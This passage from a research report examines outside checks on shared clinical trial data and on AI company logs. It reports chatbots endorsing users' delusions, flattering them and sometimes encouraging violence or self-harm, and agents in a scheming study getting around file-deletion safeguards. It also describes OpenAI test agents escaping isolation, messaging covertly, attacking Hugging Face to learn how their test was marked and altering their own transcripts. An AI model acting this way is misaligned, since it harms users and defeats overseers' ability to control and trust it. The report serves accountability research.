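None of the three surveys systematically rechecked harms unless a harm was the primary outcome, so they would probably have missed miscoded harms like those in Study 329. The surveys are good evidence that teams who share their data usually analyse them correctly, but much weaker evidence that those teams chose the right measures or recorded every side effect.

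### The trials that nobody shared

Naudet and colleagues point out that authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share their data, in which case the unshared trials would be worse than the shared ones. But there are also innocent reasons to withhold data. In the European sample, the most common was that a follow-up study was still running, which accounted for 13 of the 52 missing trials. In the sample from The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, six teams refused, two of them for personal reasons such as sick leave. Another seven never answered and two stopped answering after they had agreed to share, so it is hard to infer much about their trials.

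*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between March 2019 and March 2020. Editors had not yet filtered these trials, and the period overlaps with the one John Carlisle had studied. The journal had patient-level data for 138 of them. Investigators had judged 35 trials so badly flawed that they would have warranted retraction if published, and all 35 were among the 138. Some of the other 71 trials probably had similar flaws that nobody could see without the data.

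A quarter of the trials with data were seriously flawed, whereas the three surveys found no wrong conclusions. Part of the gap is due to the sample, since the journal did not publish most of these manuscripts. The investigators also looked for different problems, searching the files for repeated patients and impossible values, and they found false data in 33 of the 35. Recalculating the results might not expose such a trial, because invented patients can produce exactly the averages in the article.

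### How often researchers use the platforms to check results

Most people who request trial data want to study something new. Ross and colleagues counted the purposes given in the first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson trial data through YODA, up to August 2018. Applicants could give more than one purpose. Of the 100 requests, 57 listed new research on a treatment's effectiveness or safety, 45 listed pooling trials in a meta-analysis, and 24 listed validating earlier research.

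Reanalyses make up a much smaller share of publications. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications that used data from Vivli, YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and only three (3%) were reanalyses. One was the reanalysis of Study 329. Another suggested that a trial of a lung disease treatment had overestimated its benefit, and the third confirmed a heart trial. Two of the three therefore disagreed with the original trial, but three reanalyses are too few to estimate how often this happens.

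Several things could explain the fall from 24% of requests to 3% of publications. An applicant may tick "validation" as one aim among several, or reproduce a trial's main result only as a first step towards a new question. Confirmations may also go unpublished here, as they do elsewhere. The YODA figures cover one company's trials, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Validation was rare even among requests at a US government repository of heart, lung and blood studies, where only 2 of 172 applicants between 2000 and 2016 wanted to reproduce a result, according to a review cited by Burgwinkel and colleagues.

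The people who hold the data may prefer to share it for meta-analysis rather than reanalysis. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for a meta-analysis, but only 73% for a reanalysis. One investigator who corresponded with Naudet and colleagues raised the risk of "naming and shaming".

A secondary analysis can still uncover a mistake. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a trial of a programme to help people manage chronic lung disease. The trial's researchers had reported that the programme was beneficial, but when they returned to their data for another purpose, they found that they had swapped the two groups and that the programme was harmful. But researchers who are studying something else, such as how many patients drop out of trials (the subject of a recent project in Vivli's *News & Events*), have no particular reason to recalculate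 each trial's main result.

### Does the prospect of a check deter misreporting?

Data sharing could improve even the trials that nobody reanalyses, if researchers take more care when they know that someone might check their work. The best evidence for this also comes from *Anaesthesia*, which between June 2023 and February 2024 asked teams submitting trials for their patient-level data and statistical code. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that 59 of 68 teams sent data. Six teams (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, although the journal had not pointed any out. Another team withdrew its article without sending anything.

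The timing suggests that the request prompted at least some of the six to look again. But Bramley had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have found their errors anyway. The authors also had a strong incentive that researchers on a data platform lack, because the journal was about to decide whether to publish their papers. And they reported errors they were willing to admit. In the journal's earlier sample, many researchers whose trials looked fraudulent responded to requests for data by sending the false data.

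Platforms are a much weaker deterrent. In late 2019 the three main platforms listed about 8,000 trials between them and had led to three published reanalyses, so a company that misreported a trial could reasonably expect nobody to check it. Promises in journal articles to share data are not much more of a deterrent. After the editors' new rule, five of the surgical teams said they would share their data on request, but none replied to Bergeat and colleagues.

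The FDA routinely obtains patient-level data from trials submitted for approval and repeats the analyses itself, which the European Medicines Agency does not do. Drug companies can expect this check, which may help explain why large companies' trials reproduce so well. It does not prevent every misleading journal article, however. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite an article on the painkiller celecoxib that reported a reduction in serious bleeding after six months, but regulators who analysed the full year specified in the protocol could not confirm the benefit.

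A journal could test deterrence properly by telling a random half of its prospective authors, before they submit, that it will examine their data. It could then inspect the data from both halves and compare the number of errors.

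## What has it cost to share and reanalyse trial data?

Preparing one trial's data for outsiders usually takes about a week of staff time, and for two British trials it cost roughly £3,000 each. The outsiders' own work can take hundreds of hours and is often unfunded. Companies pay for most of the data-sharing platforms, and how much they spend is largely unknown.

### Preparing the data

*Resource implications of preparing individual participant data from a clinical trial* (Tudur Smith, Nevitt and colleagues, 2017) reports the time and cost of preparing data from two publicly funded trials at the University of Liverpool. SANAD had compared epilepsy drugs in 2,437 patients, and MENDS had tested melatonin in 146 children who slept badly. Preparing the SANAD data took 50 hours and cost £3,185, including overheads. The MENDS data took 39.5 hours and cost £2,540. Each cost was about a quarter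 of 1% of the trial's public grant.

SANAD had almost 17 times as many patients as MENDS but took only about a quarter more time. A statistician can write one program that shifts the dates for every patient, so extra patients add little work. Extra columns add more, because somebody has to decide what to do with each one. Free-text columns took especially long. In MENDS, notes about missed doses mentioned Christmas and summer holidays, which could have revealed dates that the statistician had disguised. The team deleted all the free text. An AI company could not do the same with a deployment log, because the log consists largely of free text.

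These figures leave out the cost of reviewing requests and handling contracts. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite an industry average of seven days per trial, which includes coordinating requests and uploading the data. Complicated trials can take much longer. *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* reports that specialists from several institutions took over a year to prepare the first batch of data from A4, a large Alzheimer's trial, and its companion study.

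A company can save money by preparing data only for the trials that somebody requests. Johnson & Johnson did this for many of its trials on YODA, and by August 2018 researchers had requested 68% of those listed. Ross and colleagues contrast this with about 15% on platforms that prepared data in advance. The comparison favours YODA because it first listed the trials most likely to interest researchers, then added others on request. Preparing data on request also causes delays. When one researcher wanted all 123 trials then listed, YODA estimated that preparing them would take six months or more, and the researcher settled for the trials that were ready.

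Preparing data on request works only if the data still exist. Liverpool could still retrieve SANAD's files about ten years after the trial ended, although they were in an obsolete database format. An AI company that deletes most logs after 30 days would have to decide what to keep before anyone asked for it.

### Running the platforms

YODA charges researchers nothing, and its partner companies cover its costs. Ross and colleagues doubt this can last if smaller companies and universities begin to share their trials too. They suggest research grants could pay for preparing and using the data, but admit that competition for grants is already fierce.

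One of the larger expenses is the secure analysis environment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) reports that Johnson & Johnson bears "considerable expense" for this infrastructure, but gives no figure. YODA had earlier used a cheaper method for Medtronic's bone-growth trials, sending approved researchers the files by secure transfer. The researchers could use any software and combine the files with other data, but YODA had less protection against someone passing the data on.

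The extra security also slowed researchers down and weakened their analyses. Johnson & Johnson's first platform had a limited number of "seats", and its programs sometimes closed without warning, so people lost their work. Researchers also had trouble uploading trials from other sources, so someone comparing a Johnson & Johnson drug with a competitor's might have every patient's record for one drug but only averages for the other. By August 2018, eight requests had been withdrawn by researchers or closed by YODA, three of them because the researchers could not download the data.

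*Assessing the research potential of access to clinical trial data* (Varnai, Rentel and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 survey of 386 researchers and others with an interest in trials. About 40% said having to analyse data on the owner's or repository's server seriously hindered or blocked research. The respondents chose to take part, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

YODA has since changed platforms. It no longer has to limit the number of users, and researchers can upload other approved datasets. But sponsors still alter their data in different ways, which makes trials hard to combine even in the same workspace. If one company removes patients' exact ages and another removes rare side effects, a pooled analysis may have to do without both. Applied Clinical Trials' *Establishing a Basis for Secondary Use Standards for Clinical Trials* reports a survey of 104 users of shared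 trial data. In it, 89% wanted to know what the sponsor had removed from the adverse event data, and nearly half wanted to know before they got access.

It is hard to tell how much the extra security achieved. By 2018 YODA had received no reports of anyone redistributing data under either system, but it had approved only four requests for the Medtronic files.

### The researcher's labour

YODA aims to decide on a request within 30 days and to deliver the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract. The team that overturned the published conclusions of Study 329 waited much longer. It approached GSK in June 2013, got approval that December and published in 2015.

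Much of the work in between was reading. The team complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* that they had to work inside a single window, use only the software GSK provided and enter passwords repeatedly. The case report forms for the 275 patients came to about 77,000 pages, or about 280 per patient. The team read the forms of 93 patients, which would come to about 26,000 pages if they were of average length. At one minute a page, reading them once would take more than 430 hours, not counting the time spent coding events and checking the coding. Reading every patient's forms would take almost 1,300 hours.

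The original investigators of the German rectal cancer trial cooperated when the five student teams of Burgwinkel and colleagues reanalysed it, but the work still took the teams several hundred hours in total, not counting training. Experienced researchers would probably need less time. The organisers asked for the data in November 2024 and received them in January, but the teams did not meet to finish the analysis until July.

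Poor documentation caused many of the delays. The data's values were in German, and an organiser had to write the missing data dictionary, which explains what each variable means. The article's link to the protocol and analysis code didn't work, and someone found the protocol on another website only in the final week. The students' file also lacked 19 records of cancers returning that were in the original analysis, so they couldn't fully reproduce one of the results. In another analysis, they matched the published figures only after moving the boundary between two age groups by a year.

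Software may soon do much of this work. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe an AI tool that cut the time needed to reproduce a study from more than 30 hours to about one, though they knew of no clinical trial that AI had fully reproduced. Such a tool could read case report forms much faster than a person, but it could not make a company sign a contract sooner or restore records that were never in the file.

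Of the first 113 projects to get data through three early platforms, 68% had no direct funding. By August 2018, researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 projects that had received data from YODA, because they lacked time or the statistical skills to work on the platform. Joseph Ross, who co-directs YODA, recalled in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that many early users treated the data as an "extra" project. YODA now checks every year whether each team is still working.

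### How many trials it takes to get one publication

The figure of 113 projects comes from a study in the medical journal JAMA that Ann Marie Navar led at Duke University. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) reports that researchers had requested 505 (15.5%) of the 3,255 trials on the three platforms. Only five of the 113 projects set out to validate a trial's main result, and only one project had led to a publication. Navar concluded that the platforms "may not be meeting the goals of proponents of open access".

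The later figures are much better.

| Platform and date | Trials listed | Requests | Projects given access | Publications | Trials listed per publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three platforms, 2016 | 3,255 | 234 | 113 | 1 | 3,255 |
| YODA (Johnson & Johnson trials), August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 82 | 12 | 23 |
| YODA, January 2026 | Over 500 | At least 431 | Not available | 215 | About 2 |
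| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,099 | 646 | 13 |

The table's figure for Vivli projects given access is the number of signed agreements. YODA had approved the 431 requests by January 2025, so its total a year later was higher.

The Liverpool figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per publication. Researchers have accessed 5,566 studies through Vivli, or nearly nine for each publication. If each study cost as much to prepare as SANAD or MENDS, preparing the data cost about £22,000 to £27,000 per publication. The true figure could be lower, because a company can prepare a trial's data once and share it several times. It could also be much higher, because company trials may be more complex and the estimate excludes the cost of the platform, the reviewers and the researchers' time.

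At Vivli, researchers withdrew 865 requests, about three times as many as the platform denied. Some may have lost interest, and others may have learned that the data could not answer their question, a common reason for withdrawal at YODA. Either way, people had already spent time writing and reviewing the proposals.

Some datasets attract hardly any interest. Medtronic's bone-growth trials used different data formats, so the company had to pay to prepare the data before sharing it. After the two commissioned reviews came out in 2013, YODA received four requests for the data, two of which led to publications. No requests came after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data the following year.

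### Mistaken and partisan reanalyses

A reanalysis can introduce new errors. One of the five student teams had trouble including the last year of data in its survival curves, and another chose the wrong variables when it counted the patients who had followed the protocol. The students could compare results with other teams and question an investigator from the original trial. A team working alone might have mistaken its own error for a flaw in the trial and published it.

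To correct such a mistake, researchers need access to the data after publication. The rosiglitazone researchers no longer had access when questions arose about their figures. YODA lets researchers return to the data for five years to verify what they published, but not to run new analyses.

Before YODA opened its data to outsiders, its advisers worried that people would use the data for lawsuits or commercial gain, or would search them until something looked significant. Ross later told the National Academy of Medicine that the "sky did not fall". Johnson & Johnson told the Future of Privacy Forum that none of the predicted worst cases had happened. Both help to run the programme, so they have reason to call it a success, but serious misuse would probably have attracted attention.

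YODA's contract forbids researchers to use the data in litigation. This makes companies more willing to share but rules out some useful scrutiny. Lawsuits produced many of the documents that first exposed the problems with Study 329.

The original investigators may also object to being checked. Some have called people who reuse trial data "research parasites". Two researchers from a British trial of whether culling badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle argued in 2010 that having statisticians routinely replicate analyses before publication would be "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise". They had published their data mainly so that others could ask new questions. The original article had reported both benefits and harms from widespread culling, but another team reanalysed the data in 2024 and found no effect. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite this as a reason to encourage reanalysis. But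 a different result doesn't show which team is right, and finding out takes still more of statisticians' time.

### Writing the plan in advance

The usual safeguard against a biased reanalysis is a plan registered before the researchers see the data. It sets out which patients they will include, which outcomes they will compare and which statistical methods they will use. If they later report a different outcome, readers can see the change. YODA publishes every approved proposal for this reason. By August 2018, 18 projects had published or submitted an article, and according to Ross and colleagues, all 18 reported the analyses they had proposed.

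A plan can also protect researchers from unfair criticism. Siebert and colleagues had independent reviewers approve their plan before they collected any data, partly because they expected companies to question its quality. Some companies still refused them data for "lack of scientific merit".

Registering a plan does not, however, stop researchers who have read the original article from choosing a method that they expect to overturn its findings. A plan may also be too vague to constrain them much. YODA checks whether the proposed methods could answer the question, but it does not review them in technical detail or require a statistician on the team. A plan also cannot anticipate every problem in the data. All five student teams submitted plans in advance, but some of their results differed because they handled details such as tied event times differently. The teams had also not agreed on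 how close a result had to be to the original to count as reproduced.

A strict plan could stop researchers from finding harms they did not expect. They should be free to investigate something surprising, as long as they make clear it was not in the plan. This freedom would matter even more with AI logs, where researchers may not know in advance what kinds of misbehaviour they will find.

### Were the early counts too pessimistic?

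Defenders of the platforms can reply that early counts missed most of the benefits, because research takes years. Ross and colleagues noted in 2018 that most YODA projects were still in progress. Eric Peterson, who directed the Duke institute behind the JAMA study, blamed low use on "a failure to get the word out", in which case use would also rise with time.

The later figures largely support them. Between 2018 and 2026, YODA's list of trials roughly doubled, while its publications rose from 12 to 215. According to the Yale School of Public Health, the 215 publications came from 166 projects, an average of about 1.3 each. If Vivli's projects averaged the same, its 646 publications came from about 500 projects, or 45% of those with signed agreements. Many of the rest may still be under way.

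Some of this research has been useful. The World Health Organization used an analysis based partly on YODA data in its guidance on bedaquiline, a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Vivli's *The Second Life of Clinical Research Data* describes a study that combined data from 90 trials and 86,107 participants and found that people were generally most likely to drop out near the beginning. Trial designers can use that result to decide when to put most effort into keeping participants.

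The defenders were right that research would follow, but these are new findings, and there is little sign that shared data is routinely used to check old ones. Only three of the roughly 90 early publications from the three main platforms were reanalyses, and the later totals for YODA and Vivli do not show whether that share has risen.

Medtronic paid to have its trials checked, and both review teams published within two years of its agreement to share the data. An AI company or regulator that wants outsiders to look for misbehaviour in logs would probably do better to fund specific investigations than to open a platform and wait for volunteers.

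## What have outsiders learned from logs of chatbot conversations?

Outsiders who studied real chatbot conversations have found many mistakes that users gave no sign of noticing, and a few cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions over thousands of messages. They cannot say how common those cases are, because people donated those logs after something had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates from their own full logs, but outsiders cannot check them.

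### Public collections

The first large collections came from researchers who offered the public free chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, along with each user's country, state and scrambled internet address. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. It covers 25 models but has less information about each conversation, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

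Some early interest was in human misuse. Zhao and colleagues promoted WildChat partly for its variety of toxic uses, and *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for searching both collections, lists misuse research among its applications. But a toxic request is evidence about the user, so a researcher who wants to learn about the model has to look at its answer.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failed conversations among 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They first dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial or explicit, which removed much of the human misuse. AI models then tagged each turn with signals, such as the user expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each conversation had failed from a summary of those signals, without seeing the transcript. It judged that 63% had failed, and in 79%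 of those failures the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

The chatbots typically failed by answering a different question from the one the user meant, or by giving a wrong answer with complete confidence. Most of this is poor work rather than misbehaviour, although the confident wrong answers often included fabrications supported by real-sounding sources.

The 79% is less striking than it looks. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations the share falls to 50%. In the most frequent type of failure, "the walkaway", the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation, and some of those users may have got what they needed. Two AI annotators agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but they could have made the same mistakes.

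The models in WildChat are also old. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.4, and found far fewer failures. The newer models' answers are test transcripts, since they weren't produced for users.

A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge unexplained spikes in its traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024. Even after some cleaning, the collection had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled addresses, about 1.4 per address. Researchers can rarely use it to follow one person for months, so it is a poor source of evidence on harms that develop slowly.

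### Conversations posted on X

Users also publish conversations themselves, often to complain. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI and scheming, and kept only those with a screenshot or a link to the conversation. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a model's users or developers do not share. From 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 separate incidents. Some involved coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones.

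The 698 incidents are evidence that such misbehaviour happens in real use as well as in tests. However, some of them involve behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared links impossible to fake, but screenshots are easy to alter.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, but wider use of agents might. We also can't get a rate of misbehaviour by dividing the 698 incidents by 183,420, which is the number of posts that matched a search. We would need the total number of conversations people had, which only the companies know.

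### Logs from people who reported delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of donated logs. From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, advertising it on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

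The team excluded non-English logs, files that were hard to process and logs without signs of delusion. This left 19 people and 391,562 messages, 31% of them from one person's log. Many of the users came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a scientific breakthrough with its help. One of the 19 died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

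The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing a behaviour that might appear in a message. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A message counted as matching a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for certain codes, including those about self-harm and violence.

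To test Gemini's labels, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand, with three people judging each one. Gemini's labels matched the majority judgement 78% of the time. Nearly all its errors were labels it should not have applied, and people rejected 116 of the 299 it applied in this sample. The error rate varied greatly between codes, as the last column shows.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged across users | Gemini's labels that people confirmed |
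| --- | --- | --- |
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 37% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |

The samples for each code are small, but the figures for sentience and romance look fairly reliable. The true figure for grand significance could be far below 38%.

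Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. After a violent message, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. (One passage in the article gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mixing up the two figures.)

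A chatbot that encourages a user to attack someone is misbehaving, even if the user is also misusing it. The 33% would therefore be alarming if it were reliable. But Gemini labelled the chatbots' replies, and in the hand-coded sample people confirmed only 3 of its 10 labels for facilitating violence and 3 of 10 for facilitating self-harm. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages. The percentages are weak evidence, but the logs do contain indefensible replies, such as one urging a user who had threatened to kill AI company staff to seek "retribution".

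Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Romance might keep people talking, or people who talk longer might be more likely to become attached.

### Did the chatbots sustain the delusions?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to test whether a chatbot only repeats what a deluded user tells it. If it does, the delusion would have developed in much the same way without the chatbot.

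The researchers built a statistical model that predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion, based on the delusional messages before it. Each delusional message raises the predicted odds that later messages will be delusional. This effect shrinks by a fixed fraction at every turn, and the effects of several messages add up. The model measures these effects in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

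| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user expresses a delusion, the chatbot is very likely to go along with it immediately, but the effect of the user's message fades to about 1% of its initial strength within three turns. When the chatbot itself writes something delusional, 44% of the effect on its later messages remains after three turns. So the user tends to start the delusional exchange, and the chatbot keeps it going largely by staying consistent with what it has already written.

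The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users but, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that they caused the delusions. Something else could affect both sides. If a conversation turns to mysticism, for example, both might write delusional messages for a while without either influencing the other. The labels could also exaggerate how long a delusion lasts. The labelling model received the three previous messages along with each one it labelled, so one delusional message may have made it more likely to flag the next.

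Mehta and colleagues plan to publish the yes-or-no labels for each message but withhold the text to protect the participants. Other researchers will be able to repeat the calculations but not check whether a message was really delusional.

### What companies report from their own logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which would make these groups at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

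These figures describe the users' condition but don't show how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic, but it does not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many unsatisfactory replies.

OpenAI does give absolute scores for its tests. On one set of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, up from 27%. But OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

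Outsiders cannot check how many conversations OpenAI examined or how often its detector was wrong. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the results because the signs it looks for are rare. The clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

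Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's behaviour more directly, using 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and two elsewhere. A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. To protect privacy, the researchers worked mainly from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

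Claude created a severe risk of false belief in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category covers confirming a delusion or providing invented information. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The true numbers could be higher, since most people who regret a message probably don't return to tell Claude.

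Not all of this is misbehaviour. If someone repeatedly asks Claude what to text a partner and Claude tells them, it is following instructions, even if the user is giving up too much control. Claude is more clearly at fault when it confirms a user's delusion.

The study's validation leaves room for error in the severe rates. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Anthropic has published the prompts, so outsiders can apply the method to other logs, though they cannot recheck these conversations.

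In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training a model to please such users could make the problem worse. The share of risky conversations in this set also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who left ratings might explain that.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. In 9% of these, Claude was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice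 and 9% when they did not.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid such flattery, so these are failures by Anthropic's own standard. An older Claude model did the grading, and staff checked a small number of its grades on conversations that users had let them read. Anthropic does not report how often staff agreed with the grader.

### Combining severe cases with company-wide counts

| Source | Conversations studied | What the researchers counted | Rate |
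| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore and colleagues | Logs of 19 people with delusions | Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29% of its messages |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, sample size not given | User showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Claude created a severe risk of false belief | 0.076% of conversations |
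| Anthropic | About 38,000 requests for personal advice | Claude was sycophantic | 9% of conversations |

A regulator couldn't estimate how many people ChatGPT draws further into delusion each week by taking 29% of OpenAI's 560,000 users, which gives about 160,000 people. The 29% is a share of messages, and the messages come from people who took part because their conversations had gone badly wrong. A typical user with symptoms of psychosis might get much better replies.

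OpenAI's count, by contrast, includes people who would have become ill without ChatGPT, and some whom ChatGPT may have helped. It may also miss people like those in the donated logs, because OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and treats isolated delusions as a less severe sign. A man who wrongly believes he has discovered a new branch of mathematics might not be in the 0.07%.

The donated logs are more useful for learning how a conversation goes wrong. They suggest that a chatbot often adopts a user's delusion quickly and then sticks with it, so a safety test should check whether a model can recover after giving a bad reply. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern among users who weren't selected for having reported harm. In the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false belief, Claude mostly validated what users already thought, and the problem usually got worse as the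 conversation went on. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to the 19 donors or to ChatGPT.

Anthropic already runs a test of this kind. It gives a new model part of a real conversation in which an older Claude was sycophantic, and the new model treats the older one's replies as its own. Anthropic says this makes it harder for the new model to change direction, but doesn't report how much harder. This fits what Mehta and colleagues found.

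The regulator would still need to know how often ChatGPT goes along with a delusion when a user expresses one. OpenAI must have an estimate of a similar rate, because it could not have calculated a 65% reduction without a starting figure. Outsiders could estimate the rate themselves if OpenAI let them apply the codes from the donated logs to a random sample of its conversations, including some that its detector had not flagged.

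## What did outside investigators learn from a company's AI agent transcripts?

In August 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, examined transcripts of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during an internal test. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages against OpenAI's intentions and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test would be marked. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts. Because this happened in a test, it is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave when working for customers.

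### The test

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

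The agents ran under very different conditions from ordinary use. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, but OpenAI had switched off that model's filters against hacking. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident. The outside investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

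### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

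The two sides had agreed on seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May and another found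 related activity on 27 June. The investigators could not examine why nobody stopped the activity then.

The investigators also saw only one transcript from the part of the agreed period before 6 July. On that date, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the system the agents used to communicate, which erased the earlier messages. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were missing no critical steps.

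The investigators had generous access for the week from 7 July. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to analyse the data with GPT-5.6 Sol. Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw.

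OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could read what it had done but could not test whether it would behave better if they changed the task. The private version of their report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

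### How the dataset grew

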